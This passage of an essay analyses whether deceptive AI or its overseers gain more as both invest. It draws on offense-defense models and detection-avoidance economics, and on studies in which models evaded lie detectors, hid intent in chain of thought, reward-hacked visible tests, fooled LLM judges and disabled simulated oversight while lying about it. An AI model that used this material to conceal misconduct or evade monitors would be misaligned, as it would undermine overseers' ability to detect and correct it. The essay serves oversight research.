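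Another essay from inside Anthropic, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, also says most current models are pretty well aligned. So these researchers mainly disagree about what happens when people can no longer follow the models' work.

### Preventing deception and catching it

Optimists often conflate two claims: that deception will rarely arise, and that overseers will catch it if it does. Belrose's argument about gradient descent, the fall in blackmail, and Pope's point about adversaries support the first claim. Resettable experiments and the ability to look inside a model mainly support the second. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other. Soares's complaint that nobody understands the weights, for example, weakens the second claim more than the first.

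In practice, detection depends on prevention. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a blog post by an alignment researcher, says that perhaps the most important good news in AI safety is that models show no very significant scheming or collusion, because developers can then use models to monitor other models. If models did become schemers, even measuring their alignment would be hard, because they already know enough about their situation.

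The two safeguards can also fail together, because a model that learned to deceive by fooling its graders has already been trained against people and tools much like the testers. If 1 model in 100 were deceptive and testers caught 90% of the deceptive ones, 1 model in 1,000 would get through. If that training meant testers caught only 20%, 8 in 1,000 would get through.

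## The case that the balance depends on how much each side invests

Testers who catch only 20% of deceptive models could probably catch more with extra staff and computing power. But the same resources could produce a better deceiver, so it isn't obvious which side gains when both invest more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that rising investment on both sides often favours the attacker at first and the defender later. They were writing about invasions and computer attacks, so their work applies to AI oversight only by analogy.

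Garfinkel and Dafoe's simplest example is a wall. A country that walls off half its border gains little, because an invader can go round, so the second half of the wall is worth much more than the first. France's Maginot Line did not cover the border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defence would plausibly have done much better if France and Germany had both spent twice as much.

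### Measuring the balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe write the contest success function as E[S] = F(A, D), where A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's and E[S] is the attacker's expected success. Success can be binary, such as whether a takeover happens, or a quantity, such as the number of undetected lies. Investment can be money, capabilities or anything else each side gives up.

They define two measures of the balance. Ratio-for-success starts from a target level of success, S*, and divides the defender's investment by the smallest attacking investment that reaches the target:

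R(D) = D / min{A : F(A, D) = S*}

If the defender invests 6 and the attacker needs only 2 to reach the target, the ratio of the defender's investment to the attacker's is 3. A higher ratio means an easier attack. Success-from-a-ratio instead fixes this ratio at R* and gives the attacker's expected success, F(D/R*, D), where D is the defender's investment.

Both measures can change as D grows. Some older definitions ruled this out by assuming that if $3 million of attack just beats $1 million of defence, then $6 million just beats $2 million.

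### A system with ten flaws

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of computer attacks, both sides search the defender's system for unknown vulnerabilities. The defender patches every one it finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender missed. In AI oversight, a vulnerability would be a way to deceive the overseer.

Suppose the system has N flaws and each unit of effort finds one. An attacker who puts in effort A finds min(N, A) of them, since it cannot find more than exist. The defender finds min(N, D) and misses the rest, which is a share (N − min(N, D))/N of the total. If the two sides search independently, the defender will on average have missed the same share of the attacker's finds. The attacker can therefore expect to keep

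E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

With ten flaws and an effort of 2 on each side, the attacker finds two flaws and the defender has missed 80% of the total, so the attacker keeps 1.6 of them on average. That average peaks at 2.5 when each side's effort is 5, then falls to 1.6 at an effort of 8 and to zero at 10.

The ratio of attacking to defending effort needed for a successful attack follows the same pattern. To expect to find one usable flaw, the attacker needs an effort of 2 when the defender's effort is 5, and an effort of 5 when the defender's is 8. Once the defender's effort passes 9, no amount of attacking effort is enough.

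A deceiver that searches ten times as fast as the overseer has a large advantage midway through this race, but loses it if the overseer can finish the search. When the overseer's effort is 5, a deceiver with an effort of 50 finds all ten flaws and can still use the five that the overseer has not found. If the overseer's effort reaches 10, a deceiver with an effort of 100 gains nothing, because the overseer has found every flaw too.

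The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that correlated discoveries favour the defender. In the extreme case, where both sides find the same flaws in the same order, an attacker with equal effort never finds a flaw that the defender has missed. An overseer could try to exploit this by asking a copy of the AI system to look for ways to fool the overseer, since the copy would tend to find the same ones as the original. This works only if the copy reports its discoveries honestly.

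Two illustrations that go beyond the paper show how the defender might never win. In illustration A, AI progress makes both sides better at searching but also makes the system more complicated, so the number of flaws, N, rises by one with each extra unit of effort (N = 10 + x, where x is each side's effort). In illustration B, there are still ten flaws, but the attacker is smarter and can see two that the defender cannot.

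| Effort on each side | Original model: flaws the attacker keeps | Illustration A: flaws grow with capability | Illustration B: two flaws only the attacker can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 0 | 6.7 | 2.0 |

In illustration A, the defender always has ten flaws left to find, and the attacker gets closer and closer to having all ten to itself. The outcome depends heavily on the rate of growth. If each unit of effort brought only half a new flaw, the defender would catch up at an effort of 20 instead of 10. Data on how quickly people find flaws in real software can help show which case is more realistic.

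In illustration B, the defender patches the eight flaws it can see, but the attacker keeps the other two however much the defender invests. MIRI's claim that the more intelligent side wins is true only if roughly this happens. There must be flaws that the overseer could not find however much it invested, even with AI help, and at least one of them must be worth exploiting. It isn't enough for the deceiver to find flaws sooner.

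### Whether oversight meets the conditions

Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that are together sufficient for rising investment to help the attacker first and the defender later:

- Local defence superiority: a route of attack that the defender fully covers gives the attacker almost nothing.
- Defensive saturation: with enough investment, the defender fully covers every route.
- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker probably has at least one route that the defender covers much less well.
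- Aggregative success: the whole attack fails if it fails on every route, but has a real chance if it works on even one.

Oversight has gaps that models can exploit. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight in laboratory tests and then lied about it. *AI Deception* points to a gap after release, when models get less scrutiny than during training and testing.

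Local defence superiority holds for some kinds of oversight but not others. If a developer stops a coding agent from editing its own tests, that route is closed however clever the agent is. A monitor that reads the agent's transcripts leaves the route open and catches some of the attempts. The blog post *offense defense balance* (2025) makes a similar distinction between plugging holes and watching them. If AI helps both sides find holes, a defender who plugs them benefits because the holes eventually run out, while one who can only watch them must spread limited attention over more and more holes.

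Garfinkel and Dafoe use missile defence to show what happens when some attacks always get through. Suppose A missiles attack a ship and D interceptors defend it. If each interceptor works with probability P, and each missile that gets through hits with probability Q, the expected number of hits is Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A). If P is 90%, every missile that gets through hits, and the two sides fire equal numbers, then ten missiles produce one hit and 1,000 produce 100. The defender does worse as both sides grow, unless it can deploy interceptors so densely that nothing gets through, which Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt. Similarly, a monitor that checks each action once and catches 90% of deceptions would miss 100 out of 1,000. A second, independent and equally effective check would cut that to 10, but the number missed would still grow with the number of attempts.

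The blog post adds that a better classifier helps a buyer who can test the goods directly, but can help a forger when genuineness depends on some outside fact, because the forger can use the classifier to perfect the fake. An overseer can run a program to see whether it works, but has no such direct test of a model's statement that it has no hidden goal.

Defensive saturation is the most doubtful condition. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) proves that a defender will eventually fix every flaw in a finite set if testing always has at least some minimum chance, ε, above zero of finding each remaining flaw in the next round, repairs work, and later changes do not undo them. The chance that any of the N flaws remains after t rounds is then at most N(1 − ε)^t. With ten flaws and a 10% chance of finding each one per round, 51 rounds bring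 this below 5%. With 1,000 flaws it takes only 94 rounds, provided that each flaw keeps its 10% chance, which would require far more testing per round. The number of flaws therefore matters less than whether testing can find each of them. Testing has no chance of finding the two hidden flaws in illustration B, so the guarantee does not hold there.

Repairs that each fix many flaws make saturation much easier. Suppose each round tests one of 1,000 flaws at random. If each repair fixes only the flaw tested, Majumdar and Chavan's formula gives an expected wait of about 7,500 rounds to fix them all. If the flaws fall into ten equal families and one repair fixes a whole family, the wait is about 29 rounds. So it matters a lot to the overseer whether punishing one lie makes a model more honest in general or only discourages that lie.

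Old fixes are harder to preserve in AI models than in ordinary software, because further training can weaken earlier safety training. New abilities also make new attacks possible. A model that can read longer conversations, for example, is exposed to attacks that would not have fitted into shorter ones. A patient deceiver needs only one uncovered attack, and Majumdar and Chavan show that if the set of attacks grows without limit, the defender can eventually stop each one and still have at least one uncovered at every moment.

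*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) sets a similarly demanding standard in a model of an AI agent and its monitor. Oversight is effective only if the monitor removes the gain from deception in every situation that could arise, including those that would never arise if both sides played their best strategies.

### When one breach is enough

When a single undetected act could do irreversible harm, overseers are at a disadvantage because they must catch every such act. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, modelled a defender who must hold every front against an attacker who needs to win only one. With enough fronts, the defender's expected payoff falls to zero, even if defence has the advantage on each front, and sometimes the defender does best to give up without a fight.

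*Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a survey of games in which two sides divide their forces among several battlefields, gives a sense of how much defence can require. The attacker's best strategy is to use all its resources against one vulnerability chosen at random, while the defender has to protect every vulnerability equally. If there are ten vulnerabilities, a defender with less than ten times the attacker's resources will be breached more than half the time.

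This is much bleaker for the defender than the model with ten flaws, in which equal effort was eventually enough. A patch stops an attack of any size, whereas a large enough force can always take a battlefield. An overseer who relies on watching is closer to the battlefield case. The defender does better if the deceiver needs several successes in a row, as many takeover plans would, because success is then no longer aggregative.

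Sharing information between defences can also make up for having many places to protect. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, compares how much one more unit of attacking effort raises the risk of a breach with how much one more unit of defence lowers it. A ratio below 1 favours the defender. In the basic case, before either side has invested in AI, the ratio is

R₀ = αN / (δs[1 + γ(N − 1)])

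Here N is the number of places to defend, α is the strength of AI-aided attack, δ is the strength of AI-aided defence, s is the defender's capacity to process warning signs, and γ, which ranges from 0 to 1, is how much warnings from one place help in the others. The formula assumes that the defender splits its processing capacity equally among all N places.

Suppose the ratio is 0.5 when there is one place to defend. With ten places, it rises to 5 if the defenders share nothing, but stays at 0.5 with full sharing. With half as much sharing it is about 0.9, which still slightly favours the defender. In AI oversight, sharing would mean letting the monitors of different agents and different stages of development learn from one another's alarms. However, the formula describes breaches of computer networks, and overseers can't share warning signs if a deceiver leaves none.

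### Which operation, and whose organisation

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in computer conflict and nine that defenders do. Slayton thinks each kind of operation has its own balance, which she calculates by comparing the value of attacking minus its cost with the value of defending minus its cost. She would therefore not expect the two lists to show that one side has the advantage overall.

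Her main case is Stuxnet, a computer attack by the United States and Israel that sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. The attackers used four zero-days against Windows, but Slayton estimates in her Belfer Center brief that the operation probably cost them much more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed the programme by less than three months. Much of the expense was intelligence, because damaging the centrifuges required knowing how Iran's engineers controlled the pressure inside them. Engineers often pass on that kind of knowledge without writing it down.

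For a deceptive AI, telling a lie might similarly take less effort than carrying out a plan. One false report needs little preparation. Covertly making a factory or a government do something specific would take detailed knowledge of the people and machines involved, and the overseer might notice the system gathering it. But Stuxnet is a single case, and estimates of a secret operation's cost are necessarily rough. Most of the cost on both sides was also for skilled labour, which AI makes cheaper. And an expensive attack can still be worthwhile. Slayton found that both sides valued the outcome of Stuxnet far more than the money they spent on it.

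Slayton also emphasises organisational skill in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* She attributes most of the attackers' success so far to their simpler goals and to bad management by defenders, who could have scanned for vulnerabilities continually and kept their software up to date. If AI oversight is similar, this is fairly good news, because a company can improve its management without outthinking a superintelligence.

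### When attack gets easier

In *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*, Tabarrok (2024) argues that people overestimate the effect of new weapons because they forget that defenders respond. When accurate long-range rifles made it much easier to shoot a president from a distance, the Secret Service put presidents in armoured cars and behind bulletproof glass. Similarly, if $10,000 of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, a navy would be willing to pay for almost any countermeasure that cost less than its carriers. Tabarrok concludes that shifts in the balance are "somewhat self balancing", since the more an attack threatens, the more the defender can afford to spend on stopping it.

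AI developers do respond this way, as OpenAI did when it paused a deployment. But unlike a rifle, which everyone can see, a successful deception hides the reason for spending more on oversight. The overseer may therefore respond to the lies it catches but invest too little against those it misses.

The attacker also adjusts how much it invests. In Bono's model, new defences at first make investing in attack more worthwhile, because there is more defence to wear down. The attacker cuts back only once the defences are strong enough.

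Even a defender who sees the threat clearly may decide that stopping it is too expensive. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, the defender chooses how fast to look for flaws, and the attacker then decides how hard to search. Suppose faster discovery costs twice the highest price at which full deterrence would be worth buying. The defender's best choice is then to search at a quarter of the speed that would deter the attacker, and the attacker finds a flaw first half the time. This calculation includes only the defender's own losses, so an AI company that would bear only a small part of the harm from a disaster has even less reason to pay for deterrence.

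Overseers may also relax when deception becomes less attractive. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes the paradox of penalties, an old result about inspectors and rule-breakers. In theory, a heavier penalty deters people with fewer inspections, so inspectors inspect less, and people end up breaking the rules as often as before. In laboratory experiments, inspectors did inspect less when penalties rose, but offenders responded more to the penalties than the theory predicts. Harsher correction of AI systems could therefore still help, though less than it would if overseers kept up their effort.

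Rebalancing also takes time. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) considers organisations that lag behind in computer security, whose attackers may have AI help before they do. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, these organisations could be stuck at the low levels of investment where more effort on both sides helps the attacker.

A delay like this matters most if the attacker needs to win only once. Tabarrok argued in an earlier essay, *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023), that the balance has been stable over history, partly because death rates in war show no clear long-run trend. A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, points out that death rates are a poor measure of the balance, since a war in which defence has the advantage can drag on and kill many people, as the First World War did. It also argues that a temporary advantage would be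 enough for an AI takeover, because a conquered people gains nothing if its conqueror later has to defend itself against the same weapons.

Another point in the reply is that an AI might not need such a defence. States that invent a weapon usually have to find protection against it, because their rivals will copy it. But an AI that made the air unbreathable would not need protection, because it does not breathe.

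## Whether better detection makes deception more worthwhile

Investing in detection changes the deceiver's incentives. Those who think deception wins the arms race hold that this change favours the deceiver, because every improvement in oversight raises the reward for fooling the overseer. A hypothetical example shows how much of this is true.

### What pays at each detection rate

Suppose an AI system gains 10 from misconduct that the overseer misses, loses 10 from misconduct that the overseer catches, and gets 0 for honest behaviour. The overseer catches open misconduct with probability p. The system can also conceal its misconduct, which lowers its payoff by 3 and halves the chance of detection. The average payoff from open misconduct is then 10(1 − p) − 10p, or 10 − 20p. The average payoff from concealed misconduct is 10 − 20(p/2) − 3, or 7 − 10p.

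| Detection rate p | Open misconduct | Concealed misconduct | Honesty | Best choice | Share of misconduct caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 5 | 0 | Open misconduct | 20% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | Concealed misconduct | 20% |
| 0.6 | −2 | 1 | 0 | Concealed misconduct | 30% |
| 0.8 | −6 | −1 | 0 | Honesty | None to catch |

The system does best by misbehaving openly when p is below 0.3, by concealing its misconduct when p is between 0.3 and 0.7, and by being honest when p is above 0.7. Doubling p from 0.2 to 0.4 leaves the share of misconduct caught at 20%, because the system starts concealing it. Raising p from 0.28 to 0.32 lowers that share from 28% to 16%. An overseer who only counted catches might conclude that misconduct was becoming rarer.

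So better detection does make concealment more attractive relative to open misconduct. Hiding adds 10p − 3 to the payoff from misconduct, which grows with p. But the most the system can gain from either kind of misconduct falls as p rises, from 10 at p = 0 to 4 at p = 0.3 and 0 at p = 0.7.

This depends on better detection also catching more of the concealed misconduct. Suppose concealment holds the chance of detection at 15%, however good the detector becomes at catching open misconduct. The expected value of concealed misconduct is then always 10 − 20 × 0.15 − 3 = 4, and honesty never becomes the best choice. Better detection still doesn't raise the value of misconduct, but it stops lowering it. Honesty becomes the best choice only if the overseer catches more than 35% of *concealed* misconduct, and a detector's record on open misconduct is a poor guide to that.

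The overseer can also make concealment less worthwhile. If concealment lowered the system's payoff by 5 instead of 3, or cut the detection rate by a quarter instead of half, it would never be the best choice. The system would then switch directly from open misconduct to honesty at a detection rate of 0.5.

### Detection avoidance in law and economics

Lawmakers have the same problem with people. The economist Gary Becker concluded in 1968 that the cheapest way to deter crime is with large fines and a small chance of detection. But offenders can spend money to avoid getting caught. Malik (1990) showed in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* that when they can, the highest possible fines are not always best.

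The legal scholar Chris Sanchirico argues in *Detection Avoidance* (2006) that a heavier penalty discourages a crime but also gives the people who still commit it more reason to cover it up. The invented example shows both effects. If the loss from getting caught rises from 10 to 30, concealment becomes worthwhile at a detection rate of 0.15 instead of 0.3, but honesty becomes the best choice at 0.35 instead of 0.7.

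The law could punish the cover-up too, but Sanchirico objects that this gives offenders a reason to cover up the cover-up, and so on without end. In theory, each layer could carry a more severe punishment than the one beneath it, but a court can hardly tell the layers apart. *Optimal Penalties for Concealment of Crime* (Stanley, 1995), however, argues that society can always redesign penalties so that criminals have no incentive to conceal. Sanchirico's objection seems stronger than Stanley's argument in the case of AI oversight, because an overseer cannot penalise concealment it does not notice. Stanley also suggests making concealment more expensive, which avoids this problem.

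Sanchirico prefers to make concealment less productive. In his example, an offender faces a $1 million penalty, so each percentage point off the chance of detection is worth $10,000. Spending $100,000 on concealment makes sense only if it lowers that chance by at least ten points, so the law should try to make $100,000 buy a smaller reduction. Just making concealment harder can backfire. If a ten-point reduction used to cost $50,000 and now costs $80,000, it is still worth buying, and the offender spends $30,000 more on it.

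In legal cases, investigators can use notes while they question a witness who has none, which makes a long, consistent lie difficult to keep up. Prosecutors offer deals that encourage conspirators to secretly keep copies of documents the group meant to destroy. Similarly, an overseer might question several copies of a model that cannot compare answers.

It is less clear how far concealment undoes the deterrent effect of enforcement. Sanchirico argues that a perfectly rational offender has already chosen the best amount of concealment, so concealment does not cancel the effect of a slightly higher penalty. But Langlais (2006), in *Detection avoidance and deterrence*, extends Malik's model and finds that more repressive policies lead to fewer arrests, while offenders may commit more crimes.

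Sanchirico also points out that lying undetected is harder than just lying, because a liar has to anticipate everything an investigator might check. He thinks a successful liar probably needs at least an hour to match each hour of successful investigation. But once a model has learned a kind of lie that works during training, it can repeat it thousands of times with almost no extra effort.

### Why training is different

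The offender in economists' models knows how much he would gain from each option and picks the best one. Reinforcement learning doesn't compare options in advance, so it can strengthen successful concealment only if the model happens to produce it.

Suppose a model produces an undetectable lie once in 10,000 attempts. In a training run of 1,000 attempts, the lie has only about a 10% chance of ever appearing. In a run of a million attempts, it should appear about 100 times, and more often once training begins to reward it. So a model may stay honest, even though deception would earn more reward, because it never happens to try the lie. This protection weakens as training gets longer or the model tries a wider range of answers, and it would also weaken if the model understood its training well enough to look for such lies.

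### Training with a lie detector

Two studies from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI tested what happens when developers use a lie detector in training. The first, *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025), describes a hypothetical company with two kinds of reviewer. Cheap reviewers prefer a lie to the truth unless something warns them about it. Expensive reviewers recognise lies, but the company can afford them only for answers the detector flags.

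Their dataset, DolusChat, contains about 65,000 examples written by AI models. Each has background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a lie that contradicts the facts. In one example, an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. The truthful answer describes the incident, while the lie denies it and mentions that usage is up 12%.

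The training, mostly of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, had four steps:

1. Cundy and Gleave used 5% of the data, with correct labels, to train a probe to flag lies.
2. They ran the probe on the remaining answers and gave a reward of 2 to a lie it missed, 1 to a truthful answer and −1 to a lie it caught. They then simulated the reviewers' choices from these rewards, with some randomness. A missed lie beat the truth 73% of the time, and a caught lie about 12% of the time.
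3. They trained the model to imitate the answers that the reviewers chose. This produced the reference model, the starting point for the last step.
4. They trained the reference model on the reviewers' preferences, using one of two algorithms. With GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and training favours the ones that score above the group's average. With DPO, the model learns from the existing pairs of answers and writes none of its own.

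The models always had an incentive to lie, because an undetected lie received a higher reward than the truth. Some models still became honest, and Cundy and Gleave found that three factors determined whether this happened.

The detector's accuracy mattered most clearly with GRPO. The trained model lied in 8% of its answers when the detector caught 95% of lies during labelling, and in 93% when it caught 57%. The lying rate changed abruptly at the point where the detector caught roughly 70% to 75% of lies.

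The average reward for lying cannot explain this, because a lie chosen at random earns only 2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.6 = 0.2 against a detector that catches 60% of lies, while telling the truth earns 1. The models learned to tell the kind of lie that the detector missed, so in practice their lies earned close to 2. Against very accurate detectors, the training data contained so few missed lies that the model used to predict rewards apparently failed to learn that such lies earned a high reward.

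The second factor was how much the model explored during training. Models trained with DPO lied less than 25% of the time at realistic levels of detector accuracy, and they lied gradually more as the detector got worse. Cundy and Gleave argue that DPO shows the model how often reviewers prefer lies but gives it little chance to find out which lies get past the detector. This is consistent with the idea that training can reinforce only what the model tries. However, methods that explore more usually produce more capable models, so developers have a reason to use them.

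The third factor was regularisation, a penalty for moving too far from the reference model. Training maximised the reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's answers have changed. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a large enough β reduced deception towards zero, while a small one left about 90% of answers as undetected lies. With a detector that caught about 90%, the size of β mattered much less. Regularisation works rather like the cost of concealment in the invented example, since the model gives up some reward if it has to change a lot to deceive.

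Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, limited exploration, strong regularisation towards an honest model, and a separate detector kept out of training to check for evasion. They doubt that all of this is practical for the largest developers, who have been using weaker and weaker regularisation. Their Llama models had already received honesty training, so models that start out less honest might give worse results.

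Many of the lies that evaded detection scored just below the alarm threshold but still higher than truthful answers. An overseer could have caught them by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms.

### Larger models

A more capable model might be better at finding the detector's blind spots. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* by repeating the procedure on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and on Qwen models. They adjusted the regularisation so that every model could move about the same distance from its starting point.

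Larger models were easier to keep honest. With a detector that caught 99% of lies during labelling, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. The researchers ran the largest model only once in some conditions, but the trend held when that model was excluded, provided the detector caught at least 80% of lies. With weaker detectors, the trend was much less certain.

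The improvement happened because the larger reference models lied less to begin with, and regularisation kept the final models close to them. With the weaker detectors, larger models were also better at learning that reviewers rewarded undetected lies, which should have made things worse. In most of the experiments, the reference model's honesty mattered about as much as the reward for undetected lies. So the result shows that detectors can beat more capable deceivers when the model starts out fairly honest and training does not move it far, but not that they always will.

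Hollinsworth and colleagues say evasion is more likely when the detector's training examples differ from the model's training tasks, or when the detector learned from another model's answers but the training uses the model's own. In their experiments, the clearest effect of both conditions was a rise in false alarms. At a 90% true positive rate, a detector trained on DolusChat flagged 0.3% of honest Llama answers, while detectors trained on other datasets flagged between 3.7% and 14%. For Qwen, the rate rose from 1.9% to between 43% and 67%.

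That is the difference between 30 false alarms and as many as 1,400 in a batch of 10,000 honest Llama answers. A company that raised the threshold to avoid reviewing them all could reduce the detector's accuracy below the level at which Cundy and Gleave's models turned to deception.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried rejecting all flagged answers instead of sending them to an expensive reviewer, and undetected deception did not rise significantly. But anyone who has read the background facts can spot every lie in DolusChat. The researchers did not test lies about hidden information, or models that reason at length before answering.

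### Penalising what a model writes

In both FAR.AI studies, the detector influenced only the labels. Developers can also make it part of the reward, so that the model loses points whenever the detector flags a response. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite work by Taufeeque and others in which models learned to evade probes used this way, although strong regularisation or a large enough penalty prevented this.

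In the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a monitor that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. They trained the model with a penalty for reasoning that revealed bad intentions. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) summarises the result as showing that the visible evidence of misbehaviour can disappear faster than the misbehaviour. OpenAI proposed leaving the reasoning alone and penalising only bad outputs.

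That remedy is incomplete. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a 2026 conference paper, found that models can start to hide bad behaviour in their reasoning even when the monitor sees only the output. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may generalise to producing safe-looking reasoning. Because the answer follows from the reasoning, safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both. The paper proposes two mitigations.

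*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, another 2026 study, helps explain when the problem arises. It separates the reward for the output from the reward for the text of the reasoning. Trouble is likely when the two conflict, so that the model needs certain reasoning to earn one reward but loses the other by writing it down. This fits OpenAI's experiment, where misbehaviour was still rewarded and only the evidence of it was penalised. The same conflict can occur without deception. When researchers penalised long reasoning in a task that involved tracking coin flips, the model began to use abbreviations that nobody could interpret with confidence.

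Zhou and Tao's own experiment shows how little an overseer can learn from a monitor after training a model against it. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on programming tasks in which it could cheat by satisfying the one test it could see, and they used hidden tests to detect the cheating. In six runs, they penalised the model according to a monitor of its early reasoning. By the end, the typical monitor score was zero in all six runs, but the model was cheating in 9% to 16% of its answers in three runs and 88% to 94% in the other three.

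For each version of the monitor, the runs differed only in their random seed, which affects the answers a model happens to try. This difference was enough to determine whether a model mostly cheated. The penalty may have helped, since a run with no monitor ended with 98% cheating. But the three better runs might also have ended with mostly cheating if training had continued, and all six used weak regularisation.

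Developers have also run a version of this experiment by mistake. OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it had rewarded some of its recent models using graders that could see their reasoning. It found no clear loss in monitors' ability to detect misbehaviour by reading the reasoning, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure of this kind would reduce that ability. Redwood Research reviewed the report, mostly agreed with its analysis, and noted that Anthropic had made the same mistake with several models. These cases suggest that a small amount of pressure on the reasoning is not always disastrous, though the companies could look for damage only with the monitors they had.

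The damage may also be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar and Bakker, 2026) reports that three models whose reasoning had become less informative regained most or all of their lost monitorability after training that strengthened the statistical link between their reasoning and their answers. If the method works as well on models that have learned on their own to hide something, an overseer who makes a mistake in training could sometimes undo it. The method doesn't reward the model for pleasing a monitor, so it avoids the incentive that caused the problem in OpenAI's experiment.

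### Better judges and better tricks

Tasks such as creative writing have no automatic test of whether an answer is good, so developers often use another language model as the judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, 2026) studies what happens when the judge gets better. The researchers used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to agree with it. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first.

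The judges that did not reason were easy to exploit. The models trained against them eventually received nearly perfect scores from their own judge and increasingly low scores from gpt-oss-120b. A larger judge only delayed this. Adding regularisation did not prevent it either, which is a reason not to rely too much on the FAR.AI results.

The models trained against reasoning judges scored well with both their own judge and gpt-oss-120b, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that the strongest model was deceiving the judges. This model, trained from an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters, scored about 90% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark. That was higher than much more capable models such as Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. The judge there was GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. The researchers rewrote the instructions to gpt-oss-120b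 several times to warn it about the trick, but it still failed to detect it.

This is the best evidence that better oversight can produce better deception. Training against a weak judge produced tricks that a second judge could detect, while training against a stronger judge produced a trick that fooled several judges. Ordinary tests of the judges did not reveal this difference. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly *less* often than a 14-billion-parameter judge that did not reason, but the models trained against them behaved very differently.

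Exploration also seems to have mattered here. Scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then sharply, as if the models had come across something that worked. Models that started from Qwen did much worse on Arena-Hard, so the result may depend partly on the starting model.

In terms of the invented example, the reasoning judges raised the detection rate for crude tricks but not for one kind of concealment. The researchers could easily recognise this concealment by reading the answers, and the model used it consistently across the hundred or so they checked. A developer who read a sample of answers during training could have noticed the trick and stopped rewarding it, at least on tasks where people can still tell a good answer from a bad one.

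## Whether added intelligence helps the deceiver more than the detector

Even if the more intelligent side tends to win, AI progress can make overseers more intelligent too. The outcome therefore depends partly on whether extra general ability helps more with deceiving or detecting. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this by having language models of different abilities play four oversight games against one another.

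### Separate ratings for overseer and deceiver

In each game, one side plays the overseer and the other plays the deceiver. Engels and colleagues recorded how often each model won in each role, then gave it two Elo ratings per game, one as overseer and one as deceiver. Elo ratings come from chess, and only the difference between the two players' ratings matters. If E_G is the overseer's rating and E_H is the deceiver's, the overseer's chance of winning is

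p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. An overseer who is 400 points behind wins 1 game in 11, or about 9%.

The researchers measured general ability with scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected a model's rating in a game to depend on its general ability in three stages. At the floor, a model is too weak to play properly, and a little more ability makes no difference. On the slope, each extra point of general ability adds a fixed amount to the game rating. At the ceiling, the model already plays as well as possible. All three stages appeared when models wrote programs to play a simple counting game, although the weaker models did not fit the curve very well.

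Suppose an overseer starts 400 rating points behind the deceiver in the game, and each point of general ability adds one point to the overseer's rating but only half a point to the deceiver's. If both sides gain 400 points of general ability, the gap shrinks to 200 points and the overseer's chance of winning rises from 9% to 24%. After another 400 points each, they would be level. But the gap shrinks only if the overseer's general ability grows more than half as fast as the deceiver's.

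A ceiling on deception would help the overseer more, because a deceiver at the ceiling gains nothing from being smarter.

### The four games

Engels and colleagues found that general ability helped both sides in the party game Mafia, but helped the overseers more than the deceiver. In their version, one player is secretly the Mafia, who acts as the deceiver, and the other five are villagers, who act as the overseers. The Mafia eliminates someone each night, and each day the survivors discuss their suspicions and vote to eliminate a player. The researchers caution that the result could change with several Mafia players, or with players of mixed ability.

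In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge who cannot see the source material picks the winner. The judge is the overseer, and the debaters count as deceivers. More capable judges did better on three of the four sets of questions, but more capable debaters did not. The researchers expected the debaters' result because the debaters work against each other. It may therefore reflect the format more than any limit on persuasion, and advanced debaters might do better if they worked together to fool the judge.

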